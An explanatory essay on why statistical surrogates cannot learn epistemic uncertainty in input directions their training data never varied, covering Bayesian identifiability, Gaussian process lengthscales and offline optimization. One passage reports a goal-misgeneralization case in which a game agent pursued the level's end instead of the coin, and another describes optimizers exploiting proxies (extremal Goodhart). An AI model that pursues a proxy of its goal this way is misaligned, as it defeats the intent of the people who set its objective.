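# Why epistemic uncertainty cannot be learned in directions the training data never varied

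## What it means for training data never to vary in a direction

Engineers and scientists often fit a statistical model to past measurements and use it to predict what would happen under untried conditions. Many such models give an error bar with each prediction, which people use to decide how far to trust the prediction. The error bar should be wider where there is less evidence. If an input had the same value in every past measurement, the measurements hold no evidence about what happens when that input changes. Any error bar for such a change must therefore come from the assumptions the builders made, the form of the model, or the way they trained it.

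The difficulty is most serious in offline optimization, the search for a good design using only a fixed set of earlier trials. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists protein engineering, materials discovery and neural network design among its uses. In all of these, a new trial may be slow, expensive or impossible. Engineers usually start with a dataset D of N designs and their measured scores. They fit a surrogate to D, which is a model that stands in for the real experiment, typically by minimizing the average squared difference between predicted and measured scores. They then run an optimizer, which searches for the input with the highest predicted score without measuring any real designs along the way. A common choice is gradient ascent, which starts from some design and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction where the predicted score rises fastest.

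Suppose a laboratory has made 200 coatings and measured the durability of each. It varied the fraction u of an additive from one coating to the next, but cured every coating in an oven at 150 °C. It now wants the most durable coating possible and lets the optimizer choose both the additive fraction and the oven temperature. Let z = (temperature − 150)/10, so a cure at 170 °C has z = 2. In all 200 rows of the dataset, z = 0.

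An *unvaried direction* is an input, or a linear combination of inputs, that had the same value in every training example. In the coating data, z is an unvaried direction and u is not. The *support* of the data is the set of inputs that the data-generating process can produce. Here, it consists of every additive fraction the laboratory was willing to mix, always at 150 °C. On a chart of u against z, the support is a line segment, but the optimizer can search the whole plane.

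### What goes into an error bar

Let θ stand for everything unknown about how durability depends on u and z. In Bayesian statistics the *prior* p(θ) is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ before anyone sees the data. The *likelihood* p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed data if θ were the truth. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution after the data:

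p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the data affect the relative weights of different values of θ only through the likelihood. Two values that give the data the same probability therefore keep the relative weights they had in the prior.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses a standard identity to split the variance of a predicted outcome, such as how long a new coating will last, into the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The *aleatoric* part is the variance that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the posterior. Two coatings from the same recipe and the same oven will not last equally long, and knowing the recipe better does not change that. The *epistemic* part is the variance, across the posterior, of the average outcome that each θ implies, and it includes uncertainty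 about whether a hotter oven helps.

Many papers instead define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to show that this definition fails exactly in unvaried directions. An input X can be 0 or 1, and J is the hidden result of a fair coin flip. At X = 0, the label is another fair coin flip, independent of J. At X = 1, the label equals J. Every training example has X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1. Even after a million examples, both values of J are equally likely, so one bit of uncertainty remains. None of it is aleatoric, because a person who knew J would predict the label perfectly. A single observation at X = 1 would remove all of it.

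Young accordingly divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce ("sample-reducible") and a part that only a change in where the data come from can reduce ("mechanism-reducible"). In the coating example, a handful of coatings cured at 170 °C would help a good deal in answering the question about temperature, while another 20,000 cured at 150 °C would not help at all. The distinction seems to hold even if people who call epistemic uncertainty reducible mean only that *some* data would reduce it. Young grants that they mean this, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect, and that in practice people often assume, without saying so, that it will be more of the same.

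### How a direction comes to be unvaried

The simplest case is a recorded input that stayed constant, as the oven temperature did. In *Design of Experiments* (2024), an encyclopedia article for chemists, Anderson and Whitcomb recommend holding some variables constant to keep an experiment small and simple, although this narrows its conclusions. They warn that if an experiment used a single lot of raw material, its conclusions might hold only for that lot, "irrespective of the sample size". They also describe a case in which a higher temperature lengthens the time to rupture for one preparation and shortens it for another. If coatings behave like that, the laboratory's 200 trials may not even rank the additive fractions correctly for an oven at 170 °C.

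The data can also fail to vary in a direction even when every input varies. Suppose the laboratory had also recorded a hardener fraction h, and had always added half as much hardener as additive. Both inputs would vary, but h − u/2 would be zero in every row. If durability rises by b per unit of additive and by c per unit of hardener, the data can determine only the sum b + c/2. Setting b = 4 and c = 0 fits them as well as b = 0 and c = 8, but with additive held fixed, the first setting predicts that more hardener has no effect, and the second predicts that each unit raises durability by 8. Statisticians call such effects aliased. The example in Anderson and Whitcomb is a laboratory that runs one preparation only on, say, Monday and the other only on Tuesday, and so cannot separate the effect of the preparation from the effect of the day.

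*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known example from machine learning. Researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and reaching the end had always coincided during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces failures of this type to the same lack of identification, in which several reward functions fit the behavior seen in training and differ only in situations that training never included.

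Finally, a factor may be missing from the records altogether. If the laboratory never recorded humidity, the surrogate has no input for it, so the prediction and the error bar are the same on a dry day as on a wet one. Humidity may well have varied in the building, but the dataset contains no variation in it. Experimenters guard against such factors by randomizing the order of their runs, which turns the combined effect of everything unrecorded into extra scatter. The surrogate then counts the effect of humidity as aleatoric noise, and only for the range of humidity that occurred. If the air conditioning kept humidity steady, humidity adds no scatter either. Unrecorded factors are a separate safety problem because someone inspecting the dataset may notice a column with only one value but gets no such warning when the column is missing.

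### Thin data are a different problem

This differs from sparse sampling, where the data vary in a direction but cover it poorly. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a paper on models of fluid flow, distinguishes "holes" inside the training data from regions that the data do not bound. If the laboratory happened to make few coatings with an additive fraction near 10 percent, its data have a hole there, which more coatings from the same process will eventually fill.

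Young analyzes a version of the coin example with noisy labels, in which some share of the training examples has X = 1. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks geometrically as examples accumulate if that share is above zero, however small, but never shrinks if it is exactly zero. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to one over the share, so a dataset of n examples barely reduces the uncertainty unless the share is at least about 1/n.

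The difference between "rarely" and "never" is clear in principle, but a laboratory with 200 coatings may not be able to see it in its data. Suppose a faulty oven cures one coating in a thousand at 160 °C, and a thermometer logs the temperature. The chance that 200 coatings include none of these is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82 percent, and the resulting dataset would look just like one from a faultless oven. Among 10,000 coatings, the faulty oven would cure about ten at 160 °C, and a faultless oven would still cure none. With only 200 coatings, none of them cured at 160 °C, the laboratory would have to know something about the oven itself to tell which kind it has.

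Extrapolation is an even looser notion. One common definition counts a new input as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all the data points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic dataset, and finds that this has less to do with how well models generalize than people had assumed. A coating with slightly more additive than any of the 200 is also outside the hull. A chemist can still extend the trend in u from the 200 rows, though the prediction may be wrong, but those rows contain no trend in z to extend.

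### The claim

Split the unknowns θ into two parts. Let a describe how durability depends on the additive at 150 °C, together with the noise, and let c describe how durability changes as the temperature moves away from 150 °C. The probability of the 200 measurements depends on a alone. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | a, D) = p(c | a)

Conditional on any value of a, the posterior over c equals the prior over c. If the prior also treats a and c as independent, then p(c | D) = p(c), whether D holds 200 coatings or 200 million. The data do not identify c, and the epistemic uncertainty about the effect of temperature stays as large as it was under the prior. In a model without an explicit prior, the architecture and training procedure play the prior's role.

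Without the independence condition, measurements at 150 °C could shift the posterior over c. For example, a chemist might believe that the additive and the heat act through the same reaction, so that a strong effect of the additive makes a strong effect of temperature more likely. The shift would then depend entirely on the link the chemist assumed, which no number of coatings at 150 °C could test.

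Two laboratories fit the same data on 200 coatings. Beforehand, one expects a ten-degree change to raise or lower durability by about 0.1 points, and the other expects about 10 points. In both priors, a and c are independent. After fitting, the laboratories will agree closely about durability at 150 °C, but their uncertainty about the effect of going to 160 °C will still differ by a factor of a hundred.

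Predictions at 160 °C may still be right, because temperature may hardly matter in that range or the prior may rest on sound chemistry. The surrogate need not look overconfident either, since it may give an enormous error bar at 160 °C, and that size may be appropriate. Haußmann and colleagues note that whether an estimator gives higher uncertainty outside its training domain depends on the method. One would expect this if the uncertainty there is determined by the method rather than the data.

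### Why optimizers make this matter

A laboratory could ignore this problem if it used its surrogate only to predict the durability of further coatings from the same oven, since they would all have z = 0. An optimizer, however, picks inputs for their predicted score, so it can move away from z = 0. Suppose the surrogate is a neural network whose random starting weights happened to give it a slight upward slope in z. Gradient ascent will then raise the temperature step after step, possibly to the oven's limit. If the slope is slightly downward, it will lower the temperature instead. Unless the slope is exactly zero, the search will leave the support in a direction that the 200 rows did not influence.

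A model that predicts well on average can still be a poor guide to the best solution. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result about maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets so that together they contain as many items as possible. With access to the true scores, a simple greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, about 63 percent. The scores are also learnable, meaning that a model can predict most of them well from a reasonable number of samples. Yet no algorithm that works from a polynomial number of samples alone can guarantee more than a vanishing fraction of the best score, whatever distribution the samples come from. The few inputs on which the model is wrong may be the ones that matter for the optimum. An astronomically larger sample would eventually help in that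 problem, but it would not help in a direction the data never varied.

In *unforeseen exploitation*, an optimizer reaches a high predicted score in a way the designers did not think of and would not want. The idea follows Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum*, in which a designer approves a scoring rule because the best option they can think of is good, but the optimizer searches a wider set containing an option that scores higher and is much worse. For example, a chemist who pictures only different amounts of additive may approve "maximize predicted durability" without considering an oven at 250 °C.

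A related failure is *extremal Goodhart*, in which a proxy tracks the real goal over the observed range but stops tracking it when selection pushes the proxy to extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, attribute this either to a model too simple to hold outside that range or to a real change in how the system behaves there, as when a coating that hardens with heat begins to char. The observed range of the oven temperature is a single point, so any change goes beyond it.

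## Why more data leave the uncertainty at its prior value

Measurements at 150 °C leave p(c | a) unchanged. The proof is short and covers every model in which the probability of the data depends on only some of the parameters.

### The proof

Write the parameters as (a, c), and suppose that p(D | a, c) = p(D | a) for every dataset D that the experiment could produce. Bayes' rule, with a held fixed, gives

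p(c | a, D) = p(D | a, c) p(c | a) / ∫ p(D | a, c′) p(c′ | a) dc′

The likelihood in the numerator equals p(D | a). The same factor stands under the integral, and since it does not involve c′ it can move outside. What remains inside is ∫ p(c′ | a) dc′, which equals 1. The two factors cancel, and

p(c | a, D) = p(c | a)

To get the distribution of c on its own, one averages over a:

p(c | D) = ∫ p(c | a) p(a | D) da

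The data affect p(c | D) = ∫ p(c | a) p(a | D) da only through p(a | D). As the dataset grows, p(a | D) usually concentrates on a single value a₀, so p(c | D) approaches p(c | a₀), which is set by the prior. If the prior treats a and c as independent, the integral equals p(c) for any dataset. The proof does not depend on the number of measurements, and it does not assume linearity or a particular noise distribution.

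The parameters do not always split into two lists, as the hardener example showed, so the general proof uses groups of parameter values instead. Two values belong to the same group if each possible dataset has the same probability under both. The likelihood is constant within a group, so data can shift probability between groups but never between members of the same group. For the hardener, each group is a line of pairs (b, c) with the same b + c/2.

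If the laboratory chose 150 °C because earlier batches had blistered at 170 °C, the constant temperature column is itself a clue about the effect of temperature. A surrogate models durability *given* the inputs, so its likelihood leaves out why those inputs were chosen. Someone who knows about the blistering has to include it in the prior.

Statisticians have known this result for more than half a century. Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach, and San Martín and González (2010) call the remark famous in *Bayesian identifiability*. The passage that opens Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts* starts with this remark, states the result above in words, and gives the inestimable coefficients of linear least squares as an example.

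A proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to one, always yields a proper posterior. The software therefore prints an error bar for c, which the data don't inform, in the same format as the error bar for a, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) says there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. With an improper prior, such as one that gives every real number equal weight, the posterior may be improper too. The analyst then gets no error bar, so the problem is easy to notice.

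### The coating data as a regression

Suppose durability y follows

y = m + b u + c z + ε

where m is the durability at 150 °C with no additive, and ε is normal noise with variance σ². The laboratory gives c a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², written N(0, τ²), independent of everything else. Because z = 0 in every row, the term c z drops out of every row, and the measurements are m + b u + ε. The proof applies with a standing for m, b and σ. After any number of coatings, the distribution of c is still N(0, τ²).

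The matrix algebra gives the same answer. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with columns for the constant, u and z. If all the priors are normal and σ is known, the posterior precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) equals the prior precision matrix plus XᵀX/σ². The column for z is all zeros, so the row and column of XᵀX for c are too. More coatings enlarge the other entries but leave the precision of c at 1/τ².

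At 180 °C, z = 3, and the epistemic variance of the predicted durability is

Var(m + b u | D) + 9τ²

The first term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The second contributes a standard deviation of 3τ at any sample size. With σ = τ = 1, weak priors on m and b, and the average additive fraction, the first term is about 1/n, and the epistemic standard deviations are as follows.

| Coatings, all cured at 150 °C | Prediction at 150 °C | Prediction at 180 °C |
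|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 3.001 |
| 20,000 | 0.0071 | 3.000 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00071 | 3.000 |

The predicted value at 180 °C also comes from the prior. Since c has a prior mean of zero, the surrogate predicts the same durability at 180 °C as at 150 °C. With a prior mean of 1, it would predict three points more at 180 °C from the same 200 rows.

It is natural to hope that the data could at least choose τ. Analysts often set such quantities by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Here that probability is

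p(D | τ) = ∫∫ p(D | a) p(a) p(c | τ) da dc = ∫ p(D | a) p(a) da

because p(c | τ) integrates to 1. The result does not contain τ. The values 0.1 and 10, which the two laboratories chose, therefore tie exactly, and an automatic search has no reason to move from whatever value the programmer typed in. Placing a second prior on τ only moves the problem up a level, since the posterior for τ then equals that second prior. Matters change if the same τ also governs coefficients that the data do determine, but that sharing is again something the analyst assumed.

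Leaving out the prior does not help either. Ordinary least squares has no unique estimate for c, and a common remedy is to drop the constant temperature column before fitting, which amounts to setting τ = 0. With 200 coatings, the surrogate's epistemic standard deviation is then about 0.07 at both 150 °C and 180 °C, because the model no longer includes temperature.

### When the prior ties temperature to something measured

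The independence of a and c did some work above, and real priors often lack it. Take the chemist who believes that additive and heat act through the same reaction. Let b and c each have a N(0, 1) prior, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. An equivalent way to write this is

c = 0.8b + r

where r is independent of b and has variance 0.36. If the 200 coatings show that b is very nearly 2, the chemist's distribution for c moves to a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation has fallen from 1 without a single measurement away from 150 °C. It will fall no further, because r keeps its prior whatever the data. It is one of the quantities for which Poirier's price falls due.

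A second chemist believes that heat destroys what the additive builds up, and so uses a correlation of −0.8. From the same coatings, this chemist arrives at a mean of −1.6, also with a standard deviation of 0.6. At 180 °C, the first chemist predicts a gain of 4.8 points and the second a loss of 4.8 points, each with a standard deviation of 1.8. No measurement at 150 °C can settle the dispute, because both chemists had the same prior for b and so gave the data the same probability.

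Such a tie can arise by accident. Suppose an analyst enters the oven temperature in degrees, so that the column reads 150 throughout, and fits y = m′ + b u + c′T + ε. The constant m′ is then durability at 0 °C, and c′ is the effect of one degree. The analyst chooses independent priors, N(0, 10²) for m′ and N(0, 0.1²) for c′. The prior for c′ looks equivalent to τ = 1, since both allow about one point per ten degrees. But the data determine m′ + 150c′. If that sum is 20 points, the posterior for c′ has a mean of 0.092 and a standard deviation of 0.055. At 180 °C the surrogate then predicts an improvement of 2.8 points from the temperature term, with a standard deviation of 1.7, where the first version predicted no change with a standard deviation of 3. This happens because the prior for m′ implies that durability at 0 °C is probably near zero, so a durability of 20 at 150 °C makes an upward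 slope more likely. Nobody in the laboratory believed this about durability at 0 °C, and the assumption entered the model only through the choice of units.

A change between prior and posterior is therefore poor evidence that the data measured something. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) make this point in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* and recommend instead changing the prior and checking whether the posterior changes with it. The prior's influence fades as the sample grows if the data identify the quantity, but it never fades for c, as the example of the two chemists shows.

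In some exceptions, the prior ties an unidentified quantity so tightly to what the data identify that the data settle it completely. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) studies models with infinitely many unknowns, such as a whole unknown curve, whose prior has an adjustable setting. The curve can contain enough detail to reveal the setting exactly, much as an endless series of draws from a distribution reveals its spread. Florens and Simoni attribute this to the prior that connects the curve to the setting. In models with finitely many parameters, they find that the same result requires a degenerate prior, which fixes the answer in advance, and they call such identification "completely artificial".

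Economists face these difficulties because their data often confine a quantity to a range without favoring any point in it. They call such a quantity set-identified, and the range its identified set. Suppose the laboratory is certain that ten degrees of extra heat does some good, but less than one unit of additive, so that c lies between 0 and b. If the data show that b is 2, every value of c from 0 to 2 fits equally well. Yet a 90 percent interval from a single smooth prior will leave out part of that range, so some values will look implausible even though no measurement counts against them. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that this happens generally in large samples. Bayesian sets of highest posterior density exclude parts of the estimated identified set, while frequentist confidence sets, which do not use a prior,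 extend beyond its edges.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, make this problem visible by splitting the prior into a revisable part, which the data can update, and an unrevisable part, which is the conditional distribution p(c | a) from the proof. They keep a single revisable part, allow every unrevisable part that respects the known limits, and report the resulting range of posterior means. In the example just given, that range runs from 0 to 2. If the laboratory knows no limits on c, the range covers all the real numbers, because 200 coatings at one temperature place no limits on c either. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of monetary policy, they found that assumptions about the signs of effects identified little on their own, and that conventional Bayesian answers under those assumptions came largely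 from the unrevisable prior. They leave open whether a researcher ought to use one prior or many. A chemist with good reasons for a particular p(c | a) may use it, as long as nobody treats its width as something learned from the data.

### When the temperature hardly varies

No oven holds exactly 150 °C, so one might suspect that the whole difficulty depends on an idealization. Suppose that z varies around zero with a standard deviation of s, independently of the additive fraction. In the regression, a coating cured at z adds z²/σ² to the precision with which the data determine c. Over n coatings these contributions add up to about n s²/σ², and the posterior variance of c is

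1 / (1/τ² + n s²/σ²)

For n = 200 and σ = τ = 1, this gives:

| Spread of z (s) | Spread of oven temperature | Posterior variance of c | Standard deviation from c at 180 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 °C | 0.98 | 2.97 |
| 0.1 | 1 °C | 0.33 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 10 °C | 0.005 | 0.21 |

For a laboratory with 200 coatings, an oven whose temperature varies by a tenth of a degree leaves almost the same uncertainty as one whose temperature never varies. Halving the prior variance takes σ²/(τ²s²) coatings, which is 10,000 for a spread of 0.1 °C and a million for 0.01 °C. If the spread is exactly zero, no number of coatings reduces the variance.

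The formula also applies to unvaried directions that combine several inputs. If temperature drifts with the additive fraction, s must measure only the part of the drift that the additive fraction does not predict. If the two are perfectly correlated, s is zero, as it was for the hardener.

The table is optimistic for two reasons. The first is that it assumes a linear relationship. Small fluctuations around 150 °C provide information about the slope there, but that slope may not hold up to 180 °C. If we add a term d z² to the model, with a N(0, 1) prior on d and normally distributed z, then at s = 0.1 the 200 coatings reduce the variance of c to a third but the variance of d only to 0.96. At z = 3, the curvature term alone contributes a standard deviation of 8.8, nearly all of it from the prior. Information about the slope grows with s², but information about curvature grows with s⁴, so fluctuations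 small enough to be harmless in production provide almost no information about curvature.

The second reason is measurement error. If an oven holds exactly 150 °C but the thermometer's readings scatter by half a degree, the recorded z has a spread of 0.05 that reflects no real difference between coatings. With 20,000 coatings, the formula gives c a variance of about 0.02 and an estimate close to zero. The surrogate then predicts that curing at 180 °C makes almost no difference, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 from the temperature term, even though all the coatings were cured at the same temperature. A column of identical values would have been safer, because someone might have noticed that the temperature never varied.

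### A contradiction between two definitions

In Young's coin example, the prior is a fair coin and is correct by construction. This makes it harder to blame the prior for the persistent uncertainty than it was in the regression, where the prior was normal. Every training example has X = 0, where the labels are irrelevant coin flips. The task is to predict the label at X = 1, which equals the hidden coin J.

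Young measures uncertainty by entropy, which is log 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. The usual decomposition splits the expected entropy of the unknown label Y after seeing the data into two terms:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain if J were known. The second is the mutual information between J and Y, which is how much learning J would reduce the entropy of Y. Researchers commonly use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the training data have the same distribution for either value of J, so they are independent of J and of Y. The epistemic term is therefore log 2 and the aleatoric term is zero at every sample size. If the label at X = 1 has a 10 percent chance of differing from J, the epistemic term is 0.37 and the aleatoric term is 0.33, again at every sample size.

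This brings two standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty into conflict. The first equates it with the mutual information, which makes all the uncertainty in the noiseless example epistemic. The second counts only uncertainty that disappears as training data accumulate, and none of it does here. The uncertainty would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both definitions.

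Calling uncertainty reducible or irreducible requires stating which further data could be collected. Young defines an acquisition class as a set of permitted ways to collect more data, and the irreducible uncertainty for that class as the lowest level any of them can reach. In the coin example, that level is log 2 for further draws from the same source and zero once the class includes a draw at X = 1. The aleatoric, sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible parts then follow by subtraction. In the coating regression at 180 °C, with 200 coatings and variances in place of entropies, noise contributes 1, further coatings at 150 °C would remove about 0.005, and only a different oven setting would remove the remaining 9.

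A further result sounds paradoxical: data from inside the support can *raise* the epistemic term. For any new observation Z, Young shows that the expected reduction equals

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

If Z comes from the support and J is not identified there, the first term is zero. The second term cannot be negative, so the expected reduction is zero or less. To show that it can be negative, Young simulated a random smooth curve observed only between −3 and 3, where J set how widely the curve could vary outside that range. At 4, the epistemic term rose at every step, from 0.0115 with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. At 8, it stayed constant within measurement precision.

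A variant of the coating problem explains the rise. Let b, the effect of the additive at 150 °C, have a N(0, 1) prior, and suppose that raising the oven to 180 °C either leaves this effect unchanged or doubles it, with equal probability. Before any data, the predicted average effect at 180 °C is zero under both hypotheses, so knowing which is true would not change the prediction. Once the coatings have shown that b = 1, the prediction is 1 under one hypothesis and 2 under the other. The two hypotheses are still equally likely, but the variance due to not knowing which is true has risen from 0 to 0.25.

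The data still reduce the total variance of the effect at 180 °C from 2.5, most of it due to ignorance of b, to 0.25. The increase in the simulation depends on counting only J as epistemic and assigning ignorance of the curve itself to the other term. If every unknown is counted as epistemic, more data cannot increase the epistemic variance on average. The result is best read as showing that, as ordinary data remove the other uncertainties, the uncertainty they cannot reduce makes up more of the total.

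When the source does occasionally visit the missing region, Young bounds how fast the uncertainty shrinks. Let a fraction η of the training examples have X = 1, let ε be the chance that a label there differs from J, and let U₀ be the epistemic uncertainty before any data. After n examples the uncertainty U(n) satisfies

(U₀/2) (1 − η(1 − 2ε)²)ⁿ ≤ U(n) ≤ (1 − η(1 − ρ))ⁿ, with ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε))

Examples at X = 0 give no information about this question, so the proof depends only on the number of examples at X = 1, which follows a binomial distribution. For ε = 0.1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains whenever nη, the expected number of examples at X = 1, is below about 0.78. With 200 examples, this holds if the probability that an example has X = 1 is below about 1 in 256. If that probability is 1 in 20, the upper bound on the remaining uncertainty is below 0.02, compared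 with a starting value of 0.37.

The bound and the regression formula describe two ways of being almost unvaried. An oven can depart from its setting often but slightly, or rarely but by a lot. The regression depends on the average of z². On average, the faulty oven that cures one coating in a thousand at 160 °C contributes as much to it as a constant wobble of about 0.3 °C, but most datasets of 200 coatings would include none cured at 160 °C.

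### Whether "reducible" ever meant more of the same data

A defender of the usual terminology can answer that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data. Under that definition, the coin example is an ordinary case of epistemic uncertainty.

Many published definitions support this. Haußmann and colleagues say that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle through more data, better modelling or better theory. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), following a widely cited survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, refers to "additional information". In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) allow for changes to the model or learning algorithm, and list a shift between training and test conditions as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty. That comes close to a separate category for the temperature question, so Young overstates the case in writing that the current taxonomy has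 none.

But some papers do use the strict reading. Young quotes an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal that defines epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data". *JUCAL* (2026) states that collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, and suggests that reducibility could serve as its definition because it can be measured empirically. In the coating regression, that measurement would misclassify ignorance about temperature as noise, because raising n from 200 to 20,000 leaves the error bar at 180 °C at 3.

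The looser reading also has a problem. If any conceivable observation counts, including a direct look at J, then all epistemic uncertainty is reducible by definition, and calling it reducible no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Young makes this point and then turns from what researchers say to what they do in practice. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. Some papers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. At least one widely used estimator, deep evidential regression, has this shrinkage built into its formula.

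An active-learning system, which chooses its own next measurements, goes wrong only if all the measurements available to it come from the 150 °C oven. If it can set the oven to 180 °C, the practice is sound. The validation practice is harder to defend. A correct error bar does not shrink in a direction the data never varied, so a test that rewards shrinking would reject the correct estimator and pass one that became confident for no reason.

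## What a Gaussian process reports in an unvaried direction

In the coating regression, the laboratory had to choose τ, the size of the temperature effect it expected. A Gaussian process is a more flexible surrogate, and analysts usually let software fit its settings to the data. In an unvaried direction, one of these settings has the same role as τ, and the data contain no information about its value.

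A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the standard definition, which is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. In the coating example, the variables are the average durabilities f(u, z) at every additive fraction and oven temperature. The analyst specifies a mean and a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. The mean is zero here because durability is measured from the overall average. Most kernels make the covariance high for similar inputs and low for distant ones. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on some measurements then gives a prediction and a variance at every other input.

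### The error bar at an untried temperature

A common choice is a product kernel, with one factor for each input:

k = s² · k_u(u, u′) · exp(−(z − z′)²/2ℓ²)

The amplitude s is the prior standard deviation of f at any single input. The factor k_u equals 1 when u = u′. The *lengthscale* ℓ sets how far z must move before durability may change much.

Take a coating with additive fraction u, cured at an offset z = δ from the usual temperature. The prior correlation between f(u, δ) and f(u, 0) is ρ = exp(−δ²/2ℓ²). Let r = f(u, δ) − ρ f(u, 0), the part of durability at the new temperature that this correlation does not account for. For any additive fraction u′,

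Cov(r, f(u′, 0)) = ρ s² k_u(u, u′) − ρ s² k_u(u, u′) = 0

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so r is independent of durability at 150 °C for every recipe, and therefore of all 200 measurements. So r keeps its prior variance, s²(1 − ρ²). The first chemist's formula, c = 0.8b + r, had the same structure.

Let m be the predicted durability at (u, 0), and let s²v be its variance after fitting, so that v is the fraction of the prior variance that remains. Since f(u, δ) = ρ f(u, 0) + r, the prediction at the new temperature has

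mean = ρ m

variance = ρ² s² v + s²(1 − ρ²) = s²[1 − ρ²(1 − v)]

The data affect these only through m and v. If v = 0.01, the standard deviation at 150 °C is 0.1s, and the results elsewhere are as follows.

| Lengthscale ℓ | In degrees | Mean at 160 °C | Standard deviation at 160 °C | Standard deviation at 180 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 °C | 0.14m | 0.99s | 1.00s |
| 1 | 10 °C | 0.61m | 0.80s | 1.00s |
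| 10 | 100 °C | 0.995m | 0.14s | 0.31s |

The models in all three rows fit the 200 coatings equally well. With ℓ = 1, an unlimited number of further coatings at 150 °C would lower the standard deviation at 160 °C only from 0.797s to 0.795s.

For small offsets, the temperature adds a standard deviation of about δs/ℓ, so s/ℓ corresponds to τ in the regression. The regression's error bar grew without limit as the temperature rose, but the Gaussian process's error bar levels off at s.

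The predicted values also depend on ℓ. Suppose a recipe scored 5 points above average at 150 °C. The surrogate predicts that at 160 °C it will score 0.7 points above average if ℓ = 0.5, 3.0 if ℓ = 1, and 5.0 if ℓ = 10. With a short lengthscale, the surrogate predicts that a higher temperature will make good recipes worse and bad ones better, although nobody has tested either kind at a higher temperature.

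### Why fitting cannot choose the lengthscale

Software usually fits a Gaussian process by maximizing the log marginal likelihood,

log p(y | ℓ) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

where y is the list of measured durabilities and K is their covariance matrix, including noise. The lengthscale enters K only through the factor exp(−(zᵢ − zⱼ)²/2ℓ²). Every coating has z = 0, so this factor is 1 for every pair, whatever ℓ is. As with τ, the gradient with respect to ℓ is exactly zero, and the search leaves ℓ at its starting value. This does not require a product kernel. It holds for any kernel in which ℓ only rescales differences in z, provided temperature does not share its lengthscale with the additive.

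In GPyTorch, a widely used Gaussian process library, the default starting value for the lengthscale is ln 2, or about 0.69. The library's squared-exponential kernel, the form used here, has no prior on the lengthscale unless the analyst adds one. If z is the input, the standard deviation at 160 °C is then 0.94s, which reflects a programming convention rather than any chemistry.

The fitted value is also easy to misread. *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, a 1995 conference paper, describes how fitting these settings leads to "Automatic Relevance Determination". When each input has its own lengthscale, a long one marks an input that hardly affects the outcome. A reader could therefore take a fitted value of 0.69 to mean that temperature matters a good deal, when it is only the search's starting value.

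Many analysts put a prior, called a hyperprior, on the lengthscale ℓ. GPyTorch adds the log of the hyperprior's density to the log marginal likelihood. Since the likelihood doesn't depend on ℓ, the fitted ℓ is the value where the hyperprior's density peaks.

BoTorch, an optimization library from Meta built on GPyTorch, supplies such a hyperprior by default and credits it to Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024). With D inputs, ln ℓ has a normal distribution with mean √2 + ½ ln D and standard deviation √3. The peak is at

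ℓ = exp(√2 + ½ ln D − 3) ≈ 0.205√D

and the search starts there. With two inputs, ℓ is 0.29 and stays at 0.29.

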